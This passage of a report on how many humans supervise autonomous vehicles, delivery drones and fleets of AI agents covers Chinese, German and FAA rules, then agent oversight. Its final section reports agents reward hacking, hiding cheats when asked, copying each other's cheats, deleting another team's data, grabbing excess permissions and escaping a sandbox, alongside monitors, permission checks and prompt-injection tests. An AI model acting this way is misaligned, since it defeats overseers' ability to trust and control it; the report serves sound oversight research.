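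The standard also includes a mandatory "deactivation override", according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a Level 3 car, the obvious user is the driver at the wheel, and the system must check that this driver is ready to take over. In an empty robotaxi, the user could be a remote officer, a passenger or a police officer, and each would need a different control. Switching off the driving system in a moving car would also be dangerous unless the car first came to a safe stop. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that deactivation must be safe and that the standard specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

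The standard regulates how manufacturers build and test vehicles, while the 2023 guidelines regulate the companies that carry passengers and goods in them. The staffing limit remains useful because a car could pass every test and still need guidance from a person.

Under a draft revision of China's traffic law, the authorities would pursue the manufacturer or importer if a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself. The company would have to prove that the driving system was not responsible. This would make it harder to leave the blame with a low-ranking supervisor, as happened in Tempe.

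### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany sets no ratio of supervisors to vehicles. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles on public roads, defines a "technical supervisor" as a person who can switch off the driving system at any time and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

If, for example, a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must enter a minimal risk condition, suggest a way past and send the supervisor enough data to judge the suggestion. The supervisor then decides whether to approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must refuse and remain in a safe state. It must also reach a safe state by itself if the link fails or if the supervisor or a passenger switches the system off. After such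 a stop, the supervisor must contact the people inside and take any steps needed for road safety.

These duties require a company to give its supervisors the controls and information they need to help, which a ratio alone would not. A 2022 regulation added qualifications for supervisors, including a technical education and training on the vehicle.

But a list of abilities doesn't ensure that a supervisor will be free when a car needs help. A qualified person can still respond far too late if many cars need help at once, which is roughly what happened in the San Francisco blackout. Germany's approach therefore needs a way to prevent long waits, such as a maximum response time that companies must meet both in drills and on ordinary days.

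### How many people each rule would need

Staffing a post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If each person works 40 hours, that requires 4.2 full-time workers, or nearly five if holidays and illness keep people away 15% of the time. The table leaves out absences and assumes every car runs all day. The wage of $16 an hour is only for illustration.

| Staffing | Posts for 3,000 cars | Workers for 3,000 cars | Workers for 20,000 cars | Yearly wages per car |
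|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person per car | 3,000 | 12,600 | 84,000 | $140,000 |
| One person per three cars | 1,000 | 4,200 | 28,000 | $47,000 |
| Waymo's level in February 2026 | 70 | About 300 | About 2,000 | $3,300 |

If a taxi carried two fares an hour, supervisors' wages would add $8 to each fare with one person per car, $2.67 with one per three cars and about 20 cents at Waymo's staffing ratio. Waymo understandably treats a requirement for a monitor in every car as a ban. A limit of three cars per person would cost less but still be expensive for a growing company. Pony.ai aims to have 3,500 robotaxis in 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026). With one person per three cars, it would need about 1,170 people on duty at a time, and about 4,900 workers in total, to supervise them all around the clock.

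Fleets need fewer supervisors if cars spend part of the day parked. With each car on the road for 16 hours a day, one person per car would mean 8,400 workers for 3,000 cars, a third fewer than if the cars ran around the clock. Giving supervisors proper breaks would increase the number needed.

### What the number guarantees

A fixed ratio ensures that somebody is on duty and that staff numbers grow with the fleet. It gives the public some protection even if companies keep secret how often their cars need help.

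Requiring one supervisor for every three cars would also have helped in San Francisco. In the earlier blackout example, 3,000 cars each asked for help every ten minutes, and 70 agents who took a minute over each answer fell far behind. With one supervisor for every three cars, 1,000 people could answer 1,000 requests a minute, more than three times as many as the cars would send. About 430 people, or one for every seven cars, could handle the requests and still have some spare time, so the rule is far stricter than this emergency requires. The right number depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes, and both will change as the software improves.

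The ratio helps much less when a car makes a mistake without asking for help, because an officer who divides attention equally among three screens is watching that car's screen at most a third of the time. Assigning one person to each car solves this, but that person can still get bored. Remote officers, however many there are, can't help if the connection is down, as it may have been in Wuhan.

A rule that sets only the number of supervisors may also encourage companies to hire the cheapest people who qualify. If a company must employ 1,000 supervisors no matter how rarely its cars need help, it can reduce staffing costs only by paying the supervisors less or training them less.

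Shanghai starts at one officer per car and relaxes the ratio on application. This partly addresses the problem, because a company has to persuade officials before it can assign more cars to each officer. Officials could base that decision on measured waiting times, the share of wrong answers and a drill in which hundreds of cars need help at once. Good results could justify ten or twenty cars per officer, but Shanghai currently allows no more than three.

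## Delivery drones under one supervisor

Chinese rules allow at most three driverless taxis for each remote officer. Aviation regulators began with a stricter limit but have since let one pilot supervise dozens of drones. Under Part 107, the US regulations for drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg), a pilot may fly only one drone at a time and must normally be able to see it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive these rules for a company that has another way to fly safely.

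### The conditions in two waivers

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, lets one pilot fly up to 50 drones. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline, a competitor, allows only 10, but they can fly out of the pilot's sight, at greater heights and in poorer visibility. Both waivers rely on a geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps each drone inside a set area.

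| Condition | Wing | Zipline |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 28 to August 31, 2025 | November 19, 2025 to July 2, 2027 |
| Drones per pilot | Up to 50 | Up to 10 |
| Maximum height | 200 feet, or 400 with advance notice to other pilots | 699 feet at one site, 2,600 at another |
| People in the area | Only those taking part | Only those taking part |
| Crew training | Aircraft limits, programming, abnormal procedures, avoiding air traffic, crew coordination | The same, plus training for observers in scanning and radio calls |
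| Alerts to the pilot | Degraded performance, crossing the geofence, lost link, intruders | The same |
| If the link fails | A separate system brings the drone down inside the area | The drone follows a set route to regain the link, then a lost-link procedure; it also has the separate system |

Zipline needs observers as well as a supervisor for its ten drones. It must post enough of them to watch the airspace for at least two miles around every drone in flight. If that took three observers, four people, including the supervisor, would be looking after ten drones, or one person for every 2.5 drones.

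The observers give the pilot time to act. If a small plane at 100 knots and a drone at 60 mph are flying straight towards each other from two miles apart, they will meet in about 41 seconds. In that time an observer has to notice the plane and tell the pilot, who has to work out which drone is in danger and move it. That is feasible if the observer sees the plane early, but if the aircraft are already half a mile apart, the observer and pilot have only about ten seconds.

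Neither waiver covers ordinary home delivery. Both keep the public out of the flying area, and Zipline's forbids carrying other people's property for payment. Paid deliveries need separate permission under the FAA's rules for air carriers. Wing was already asking the agency to adapt those rules, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2019). Wing's limit of 50 drones applied to closed sites over one summer, so it is weak evidence of how many drones a pilot could safely supervise above a suburb.

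### From one drone to fifty

Australia also limits each pilot to one drone by default. According to the Civil Aviation Safety Authority's *Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024), the authority can approve more after examining a company's training, fail-safes and displays, and how much its pilots can handle. Its inspectors usually visit the site to test the geofence and watch the crew work.

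The highest reported ratio for home delivery comes from Australia. When it expanded to Melbourne, Wing (2024) announced that one pilot could now oversee up to 50 drones in the air, more than three times its previous limit, which dronenews.africa's *Wing, DoorDash take drone delivery into Melbourne* puts at about 15. Wing says it earned the increase by showing that its aircraft and operations were safe over five years of deliveries to Australian homes.

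The figure of 50 comes from Wing's account of its approval, and the regulator's public documents do not confirm it. CASA's *Drone delivery services* says only that Wing always has a licensed pilot "at the helm", and the exemption that CASA (2024) gave Wing to fly near people and over populated areas sets no ratio of drones to pilots either.

Other companies have received very different limits. Australian Aviation reported that Swoop Aero could fly five drones per pilot and planned to reach 30 across three continents. In the United States, the FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) lets Hylio, which makes farm drones, fly three at once.

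| Year | Company | Country | Drones per pilot | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Swoop Aero | Australia | 5 | Deliveries run from a remote centre |
| 2023 | Matternet | United States | 20 | Deliveries |
| 2024 | Wing | Australia | 50 | Home deliveries |
| 2024 | Hylio | United States | 3 | Farm work with drones over 55 pounds |
| 2025 | Wing | United States | 50 | Flights over closed sites |
| 2025 | Zipline | United States | 10 | Flights over closed sites, with observers |
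| 2026 | Sunflower Labs | United States | 6 | Security patrols |

The number of drones each pilot is permitted to supervise has not risen steadily. Each number applies to a particular aircraft and place, and some may be what the company asked for. The numbers are also maximums, so a pilot with permission for 50 drones may usually have far fewer in the air.

Delivery companies would need fewer pilots if each could supervise more drones. DroneXL, a drone news site, lists 75 authorised Zipline sites around Dallas and Fort Worth, with up to 400 flights a day each, or 30,000 in all. If each flight lasted 15 minutes and take-offs were spread evenly over 24 hours, about 310 drones would be in the air at any moment. Zipline would then need about 310 pilots on duty with one pilot per drone, 32 with one for every ten drones, and seven with one for every 50.

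### How software took over the pilot's work

A pilot flying one drone by hand chooses the route, steers, looks out for other aircraft, deals with faults and lands. Under both waivers, the company plans the route in advance as a series of points and programs the drone to follow it. The control station must be set up to automatically start emergency actions, such as sending the drone home, lowering it or holding it in place. The pilot can still fly by hand when necessary.

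Keeping drones apart is harder when several companies use the same sky, as Wing and Zipline do around Dallas. In a statement quoted by dronenews.africa, the FAA says companies there share their planned routes through a traffic management system, in which "the industry manages the airspace with rigorous FAA safety oversight."

Suppose a Wing drone is due to cross a street at 12:05, and Zipline wants to send one through the same spot at the same time and height. The software can compare the plans before take-off, when waiting is safe, and Zipline can delay its flight or choose another route. Neither pilot then has to notice the drones converging in the last seconds before a collision.

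Sharing plans helps less with aircraft that have not filed one, such as a police helicopter or a small private plane. The waivers require the pilot to monitor a receiver for the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast, but not every aircraft sends them. The waivers don't require the drone to have collision sensors, but any it has must be working. The FAA's exemption for UPS's drone subsidiary describes another approach, a planned ground-based surveillance system to support flights beyond the pilot's sight.

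A shared system could also fail for several companies at once, much as a single fault may have stopped Baidu's taxis in Wuhan. Drones on the ground could stay there, but those in the air would need a way to finish their flights safely without the system.

Australia has built a central drone traffic management system, which is meant to let drones fly safely alongside passenger and cargo aircraft. Australian Aviation's *Airservices launches new drone traffic management system* (2026) reports that Airservices, the country's air traffic agency, had worked on it since 2024 with the safety regulator and private companies.

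### What the supervisor still does

The pilot's remaining work begins before take-off. US waivers require the pilot to survey the site for obstacles, check the signal along the whole route and complete a risk assessment. Someone must also confirm before every flight that the geofence and the emergency landing system work. Once the drones are flying, the pilot responds to alerts. According to *Privatising the sky*, an article from the University of Melbourne, a Wing pilot monitors several flights at once and can take over or land a drone if necessary.

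With 50 drones in the air, if the pilot is to be busy no more than 70% of the time, each drone can take up only 1.4% of the pilot's time, or about 13 seconds of a 15-minute flight. That is too little to monitor a flight properly, so the pilot has to rely on drones to request attention, and most flights must need none. If a drone goes wrong without raising an alert, the chance that the pilot happens to be looking at it is about 2%.

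Alerts don't guarantee that one person can keep up with several drones either. Students supervising just four simulated drones left more requests unanswered after the first 45 minutes. CASA warns that a pilot may struggle to identify which drone is in trouble, especially when the control stations are not integrated. It also warns that drones are harder to keep track of when they are in separate places, and it expects some companies to need extra crew.

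A pilot can also shut down the whole operation. Zipline's waiver requires all flights to end as soon as it is safe if the GPS signal fails, if an outside aircraft enters the area, or if the pilot loses two-way contact with any observer. These are sensible conditions for human stop authority because the pilot can recognise them without diagnosing a fault in a particular drone.

### Stopping a machine in the air

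Unlike a car, a drone cannot stop and wait indefinitely, because hovering drains its battery and cutting its motors makes it fall. It can return to base if it has enough charge, land nearby, or come down under a parachute, but a supervisor who acts late will have fewer of these options.

A falling drone can kill someone even though it is much lighter than a car. According to DroneXL, a loaded Zipline drone weighs 63 pounds (28.6 kg). Ignoring air resistance, a drone of that weight dropped from 400 feet would hit the ground in about five seconds, with about a quarter of the energy of a two-tonne taxi travelling at 25 mph. A parachute that slowed it to 5 metres a second would cut the impact energy by about 99%.

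The parachute takes longer, though, and nobody can control where the drone lands. From 400 feet the descent would last about 24 seconds, long enough for a wind of 5 metres a second to carry the drone some 120 metres sideways. It might come down in a garden or on a busy road.

Wing's drones in Australia are designed to land slowly by themselves when something goes wrong, with strobe lights flashing, and the company sends a crew to collect them. The pilot doesn't have to make a quick decision, which matters when a fault affects many drones at once. If all 50 of a pilot's drones lost their GPS signal and the pilot spent ten seconds deciding what to do with each, the last drone would wait more than eight minutes.

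A single command to every drone would be quicker but could be drastic. CASA says sometimes the only viable way to protect people is to terminate every flight in a swarm. That may be acceptable above an empty field, but above a suburb it would mean 50 unplanned landings, so each drone needs a way to choose a safe landing place or enough battery to get home.

### The safety record

According to DroneXL's tracker, Zipline has made 2.5 million deliveries over 140 million miles with no serious injuries. If the rate were one serious injury per 800,000 deliveries, the chance of completing 2.5 million without one would be about 4%, so the true rate is probably lower.

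Zipline has also flown ten times the distance a driverless taxi company would need to drive without a serious crash to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. But the miles are not equivalent, because Zipline has done much of its flying over rural Africa, where a falling drone is less likely to hit anyone than in Dallas.

The tracker also lists two parachute landings in Texas, one in Greenville in July and one in Cypress in September. The parachute is the last safeguard, so something had already gone wrong in each case. The count alone can't show whether a supervisor had an earlier chance to bring the drone home and missed it.

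In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Drones in a fleet generally use the same maps and detection software, so if one fails to avoid an obstacle, the next can hit it too. After a first crash, the most valuable response is to keep every other drone away from the spot, which a computer could do faster than a pilot. The waivers require that one drone's failure not interfere with the others, but this doesn't cover an obstacle that they all fail to detect.

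Regulators could find out much more about what supervisors contribute. CASA's 2024 exemption required Wing to record every incident and accident each month, analyse the causes and note what it had done in response. Wing must keep those records for seven years, but the exemption doesn't require it to publish them. Companies have volunteered little information themselves. DroneXL reports that Zipline fully answered five of the outlet's 30 questions, while Amazon and Wing answered none.

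As with Waymo, a good record doesn't show how much the human supervisors help. Measuring that would require figures on how many alerts each pilot receives and how often the pilot's response changes the outcome.

### Responsibility under Part 108

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes a new Part 108, which would replace case-by-case waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight with standing rules. The operating company would be responsible for safety. It would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee the whole operation, and flight coordinators who could each watch several aircraft.

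DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists some of the company's other duties. It would have to design suitable training, keep detailed records, make sure staff were qualified and fit for duty, and protect its systems from attack. Some employees would need federal security checks.

Each existing waiver already names a "responsible person" at the company, who answers for the safety of the operation and must ensure that the pilot follows the conditions. UPS's plans also included a supervisor's station alongside those of its pilots. Part 108 would make arrangements like these the normal way of running a fleet, so the change is less abrupt than it sounds.

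A good argument for holding the company responsible is that it chooses the aircraft, the software, the routes and the number of drones per person, while a flight coordinator controls none of these. Being responsible also gives the company a reason to make these choices well, which Uber lacked when a lone operator took most of the legal blame for the crash in Tempe. However, if responsibility is shared across a company, no individual may end up responsible. Naming one operations supervisor helps, provided that person can ground the fleet even when managers want to keep flying.

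The proposal would also allow aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their cargo to fly as high as 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). That weight is 24 times the Part 107 limit, and a coordinator's mistake with an aircraft that size could do far more damage than one with a light delivery drone.

The fiercest dispute is over which aircraft must yield. In some circumstances, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, an association of private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. This seems the safer rule if the sensors are good enough, because a drone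 is hard to see from a moving cockpit and a coordinator with many drones can't be expected to spot the plane.

Congress gave the FAA until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule, and the agency missed the deadline. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a White House office was still reviewing the rule on December 8, five months after receiving it. An executive order had called for the rule by the spring. The drone industry's association is pressing for publication and wants a clear way for companies with waivers to move to the new system. Until the rule is published, those companies still need individual permission.

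### Why drones have higher limits than Chinese taxis

Weight is the most obvious explanation. A small drone carries less energy than a car, and the limits on drones per pilot offer some support, since Hylio's heavy farm drones are limited to three and Wing's lighter ones to 50. But Hylio asked for three, so the FAA may not have considered whether one pilot could handle more. Zipline's lower limit could also reflect its greater heights and poorer visibility rather than weight.

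Delivery drones are also easier to supervise because they carry no passengers. A company can sacrifice a drone to protect people on the ground, and nobody on board needs to be reassured or rescued. Yet China's staffing rules are stricter for driverless goods vehicles than for some passenger taxis.

Emptier space is probably more important. A drone spends most of its flight away from the pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars that a taxi must constantly react to, so it should need help less often. Its company can also keep it on the ground if the weather or the traffic looks bad. A flight ends within minutes, whereas a taxi may spend the whole day in traffic. These advantages will shrink as the sky gets busier, so a ratio of drones to supervisors that is safe over a quiet part of Melbourne could be too high above Dallas with 30,000 flights a day.

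Much of the difference comes from China's decision to set a low limit, not from the aircraft themselves. Waymo's ratio of about 1:43 is close to Wing's 1:50, even though Waymo's taxis are heavy, carry passengers and share crowded streets. The comparison is rough because Waymo's figure includes parked cars, while Wing's is a maximum for drones in flight.

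## Fleets of AI software agents

Wing may let one pilot oversee 50 drones, but a company can run far more software agents without building any machines. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model reads its instructions and chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. An agent can also direct other agents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a lead agent divides a job among several agents that work at the same time.

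In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. The researcher did not have to check every line, because a program can verify each step of such a proof.

Most work has no equivalent check. The same month, Anthropic said that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system, as CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work. Reviewing that work hour for hour would take one person about ten years of 40-hour weeks.

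### How agents differ from vehicles

A company with enough computing power can start a thousand copies of an agent at once. The copies use the same model, so they share its weaknesses, and they act faster than a person can read. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. At ten seconds a message, one person would need almost five working weeks to read them all.

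Stopping an agent also doesn't restore a file it has deleted or recall an email it has sent. In one test scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. A deletion like that can take less than a second, so by the time a supervisor notices it, it is too late to prevent it.

One advantage agents have over vehicles is that they can usually wait. A car at 40 mph keeps moving while a person thinks, but software can hold an agent's next action until someone approves it. Pausing rarely puts anyone in danger, though an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

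### Asking permission for each action

Claude Code originally asked people to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A plan may be easier to judge because it covers the whole job, though users can also reject one because they would do the work differently.

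Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. They also gave the same commands to an automatic check, an AI classifier that blocks actions it judges risky. The published totals give this breakdown:

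| | Person blocked the command | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automatic check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's performance did not change with the length of the session.

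Having a person review everything that the check allowed would have caught only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people and the check tended to miss the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer protecting a real company's files, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the tool, and it gives no figure for how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. That figure matters because a check that blocked nearly everything would also catch most dangers. Still, people did so badly that, even allowing for these objections, human approval of each action is unlikely to work as a main safeguard.

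Anthropic's data from real use also favor the automatic check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode, so some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Approval also becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If 50 agents each asked for permission once a minute, one person would have 1.2 seconds for each request. Even with more time, a person reviewing actions one by one can miss their combined effect. An agent might read a customer list, compress it and upload the file, and each step could look routine. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to track the intent of work lasting hours or days.

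### What experienced users do

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. Among users with about 750 sessions of experience, that share was more than 40%, according to Blockchain News, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%.

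Experienced users therefore check fewer actions in advance but step in more often while the agent is working. They may be targeting their checks better, having learned when an agent is likely to go wrong. But interruptions could also rise simply because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing permission, and have to interrupt instead. People who use the tool 750 times may also differ from those who give up early.

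Other data suggest that some users check less. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had set it to run any command without asking, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Settings this broad let dangerous commands run unchecked along with routine ones.

Users check individual actions less as they gain experience, but nobody has shown that they get better at choosing which ones to check. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with new and experienced users and comparing how many dangerous actions each group stops.

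On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so fewer people now face the choice.

### How many cheats a reviewer would have to catch

An agent can also fail in less obvious ways than deleting files. It may pass the test of its work without doing the work properly, for example by altering the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

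Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The number of cheats that get past a reviewer is:

missed cheats = runs × cheating rate × (1 − share caught)

The table applies this to 1,000 runs, using the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment (13.6% for people and 89% for the automatic check) because no comparable figures exist for these scenarios.

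| Model | Cheating rate | Cheats in 1,000 runs | Missed by a person | Missed by an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 | 35 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 | 69 | 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 | 440 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 | 543 | 69 |

Reviewers reading finished runs have more time than people clicking through requests, so they might do better than this. But at ten minutes a run, reviewing 1,000 runs would take 167 hours. With the model that cheated least, a reviewer would come across a case of cheating about once every 21 hours, and the laboratory experiments on rare signals suggest that many reviewers would miss it.

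Choosing a different model can reduce the number of cheats far more than adding reviewers can, but the rates are uncertain. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. That is 12 to 78 cheats in 1,000 runs.

Gray Swan designed the scenarios to measure cheating, so they probably offer tempting shortcuts more often than ordinary work does. If only one real task in ten offered such a shortcut, the range of 8 to 628 cheats would fall to about 1 to 63. Long jobs could raise the numbers by giving an agent many chances to cheat.

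Estimates of how often AI agents cheat vary widely, even for similar tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares an earlier government audit, which found cheating in 0.3% of records from a cybersecurity test, with a newer study, which found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. The percentages have different denominators, which explains only part of the gap. In the newer study, the strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, which would still leave 85 cheats in 1,000 runs.

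There is less evidence about everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Of these, 17.2% involve destructive actions, and an AI classifier rated 3.4% of all the reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports show that ordinary users encounter destructive errors as well as cheating, but they are unverified, and shares of complaints don't measure how often agents misbehave.

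Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable shortcut. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to deceive. An agent may therefore conceal an error it has detected, unlike a confidently wrong car, which fails to ask for help because it has not noticed the error.

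### When agents copy each other

The estimate for 1,000 runs assumes each agent works alone. Agents that share their work can also spread their mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. The effect carried over to new problems, even with no teammates' work to copy. On these, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

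Cheating continued after the first cheat was caught. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. A supervisor who finds a cheat should therefore remove it from the shared record, and may need to restart agents that have already seen it. Speed matters more in a connected fleet, because a few cheats can become hundreds before anyone reads the first one.

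The percentages depend on the setup. In one condition, Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and a third of them cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Agents with stricter instructions might cheat less. But a company can't safely estimate the risk from a fleet by testing one agent and multiplying by the number of agents.

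### Limits set before the work starts

Because people miss so much, companies are turning to restrictions that work whether or not anyone is watching. The simplest is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent that needed read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full control of the account, and an automatic check blocked it. An agent that cannot grant itself new roles could not have used that role even if the check had failed.

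Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* reports a test in which researchers told five leading models to cheat. One fixed rule on how the agents could use their tools cut successful cheats by about 79%. Dang works for a vendor with an interest in the result, but a fixed rule plausibly helps because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. However, a rule can block only what its designers foresaw, and some cheats still worked.

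An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits the damage an agent can do by cutting it off from other systems. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but troublesome to maintain, because each new ability needs its own configuration. But the OpenAI agents that exchanged 70,000 messages escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

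Companies can also make actions reversible. If an agent's "delete" command moves files into a store that keeps them for 30 days, a reviewer has 30 days instead of a fraction of a second to notice a mistake. Backups and saved versions let people undo changes to documents and code. It makes sense to keep human approval for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending private data to an outsider. A person can give each request proper attention if there are three a day, but not if there are three hundred.

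### Using AI to monitor AI

Other AI systems can review what the agents do and pass suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated review, with people responding to the cases that remain. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, and that an automated investigator can page staff.

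The main argument for AI monitors is that they don't tire and that a company can add more as its fleet grows. IT Brief Australia reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor checked tens of millions of agent runs and produced roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs. A small team could investigate that many alerts, even though no team could have read all the runs.

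Suppose agents cheat in eight of 1,000 runs, and a monitor flags 90% of those eight and 1% of the rest. People would have to read about 17 runs instead of all 1,000, and about seven of the 17 would involve cheating. At ten minutes per run, the reading would take less than three hours.

The monitor must also be fast enough to stop an action before it happens. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's earlier system reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, which helps engineers find and fix a pattern but can't prevent the action. Claude Code's automatic check runs before each action. After it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge requests without recent practice, in a session that is already going badly.

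Critics object that an AI monitor may make the same errors as the agents it watches, especially if both come from the same developer and learned from similar data. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cheats will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the second adds nothing if it misses exactly the same cheats as the first. Using a model from another developer might reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar data may still share some errors. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating.

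A second objection is that people end up checking summaries instead of the original records. If a monitor's summary leaves out the one command that mattered, the reviewer has no reason to look further and lacks the information needed to use their authority. Monitors should at least link each claim in a summary to the original record, and reviewers should sometimes read that record even when the summary looks fine.

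Attackers may also try to mislead an agent or its monitor, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 720 such attacks against three Claude models protected by the automatic check, and none succeeded. Most of that resistance came from the models themselves, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the safeguards off. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found more weaknesses with a harder test. Anthropic strengthened the check during the work, reducing the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that the check missed from 12% to 7%.

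Even so, the case for AI monitors is stronger than the case for having people watch every action. The objections show that companies need other safeguards alongside the monitors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

### Checking a sample

People can't read every run, but they can read a random sample. If eight of 1,000 runs contain cheats, a reviewer who reads 50 has about a one-in-three chance of picking at least one of the eight. Raising the chance to 95% would mean reading about 310 runs, and most of the cheats would still go unread.

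Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch each rare cheat, but it can show when cheating is common. For a model that cheated in 628 of 1,000 runs, a random sample of five would almost certainly include a cheat. A company should also sample the runs that its monitor passed as safe, because alerts don't show what the monitor misses.

CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, built an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating. People confirmed every case it reported as successful cheating, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, warns that the tool may have missed others. Efroni's method avoids part of this problem by planting shortcuts in tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. A company could plant shortcuts in a test environment to measure how many cheats its monitors and reviewers catch, which is much safer than staging failures in a moving car.

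### Stopping every job from one place

If monitoring finds something serious, someone has to be able to stop the agents quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the sequence:

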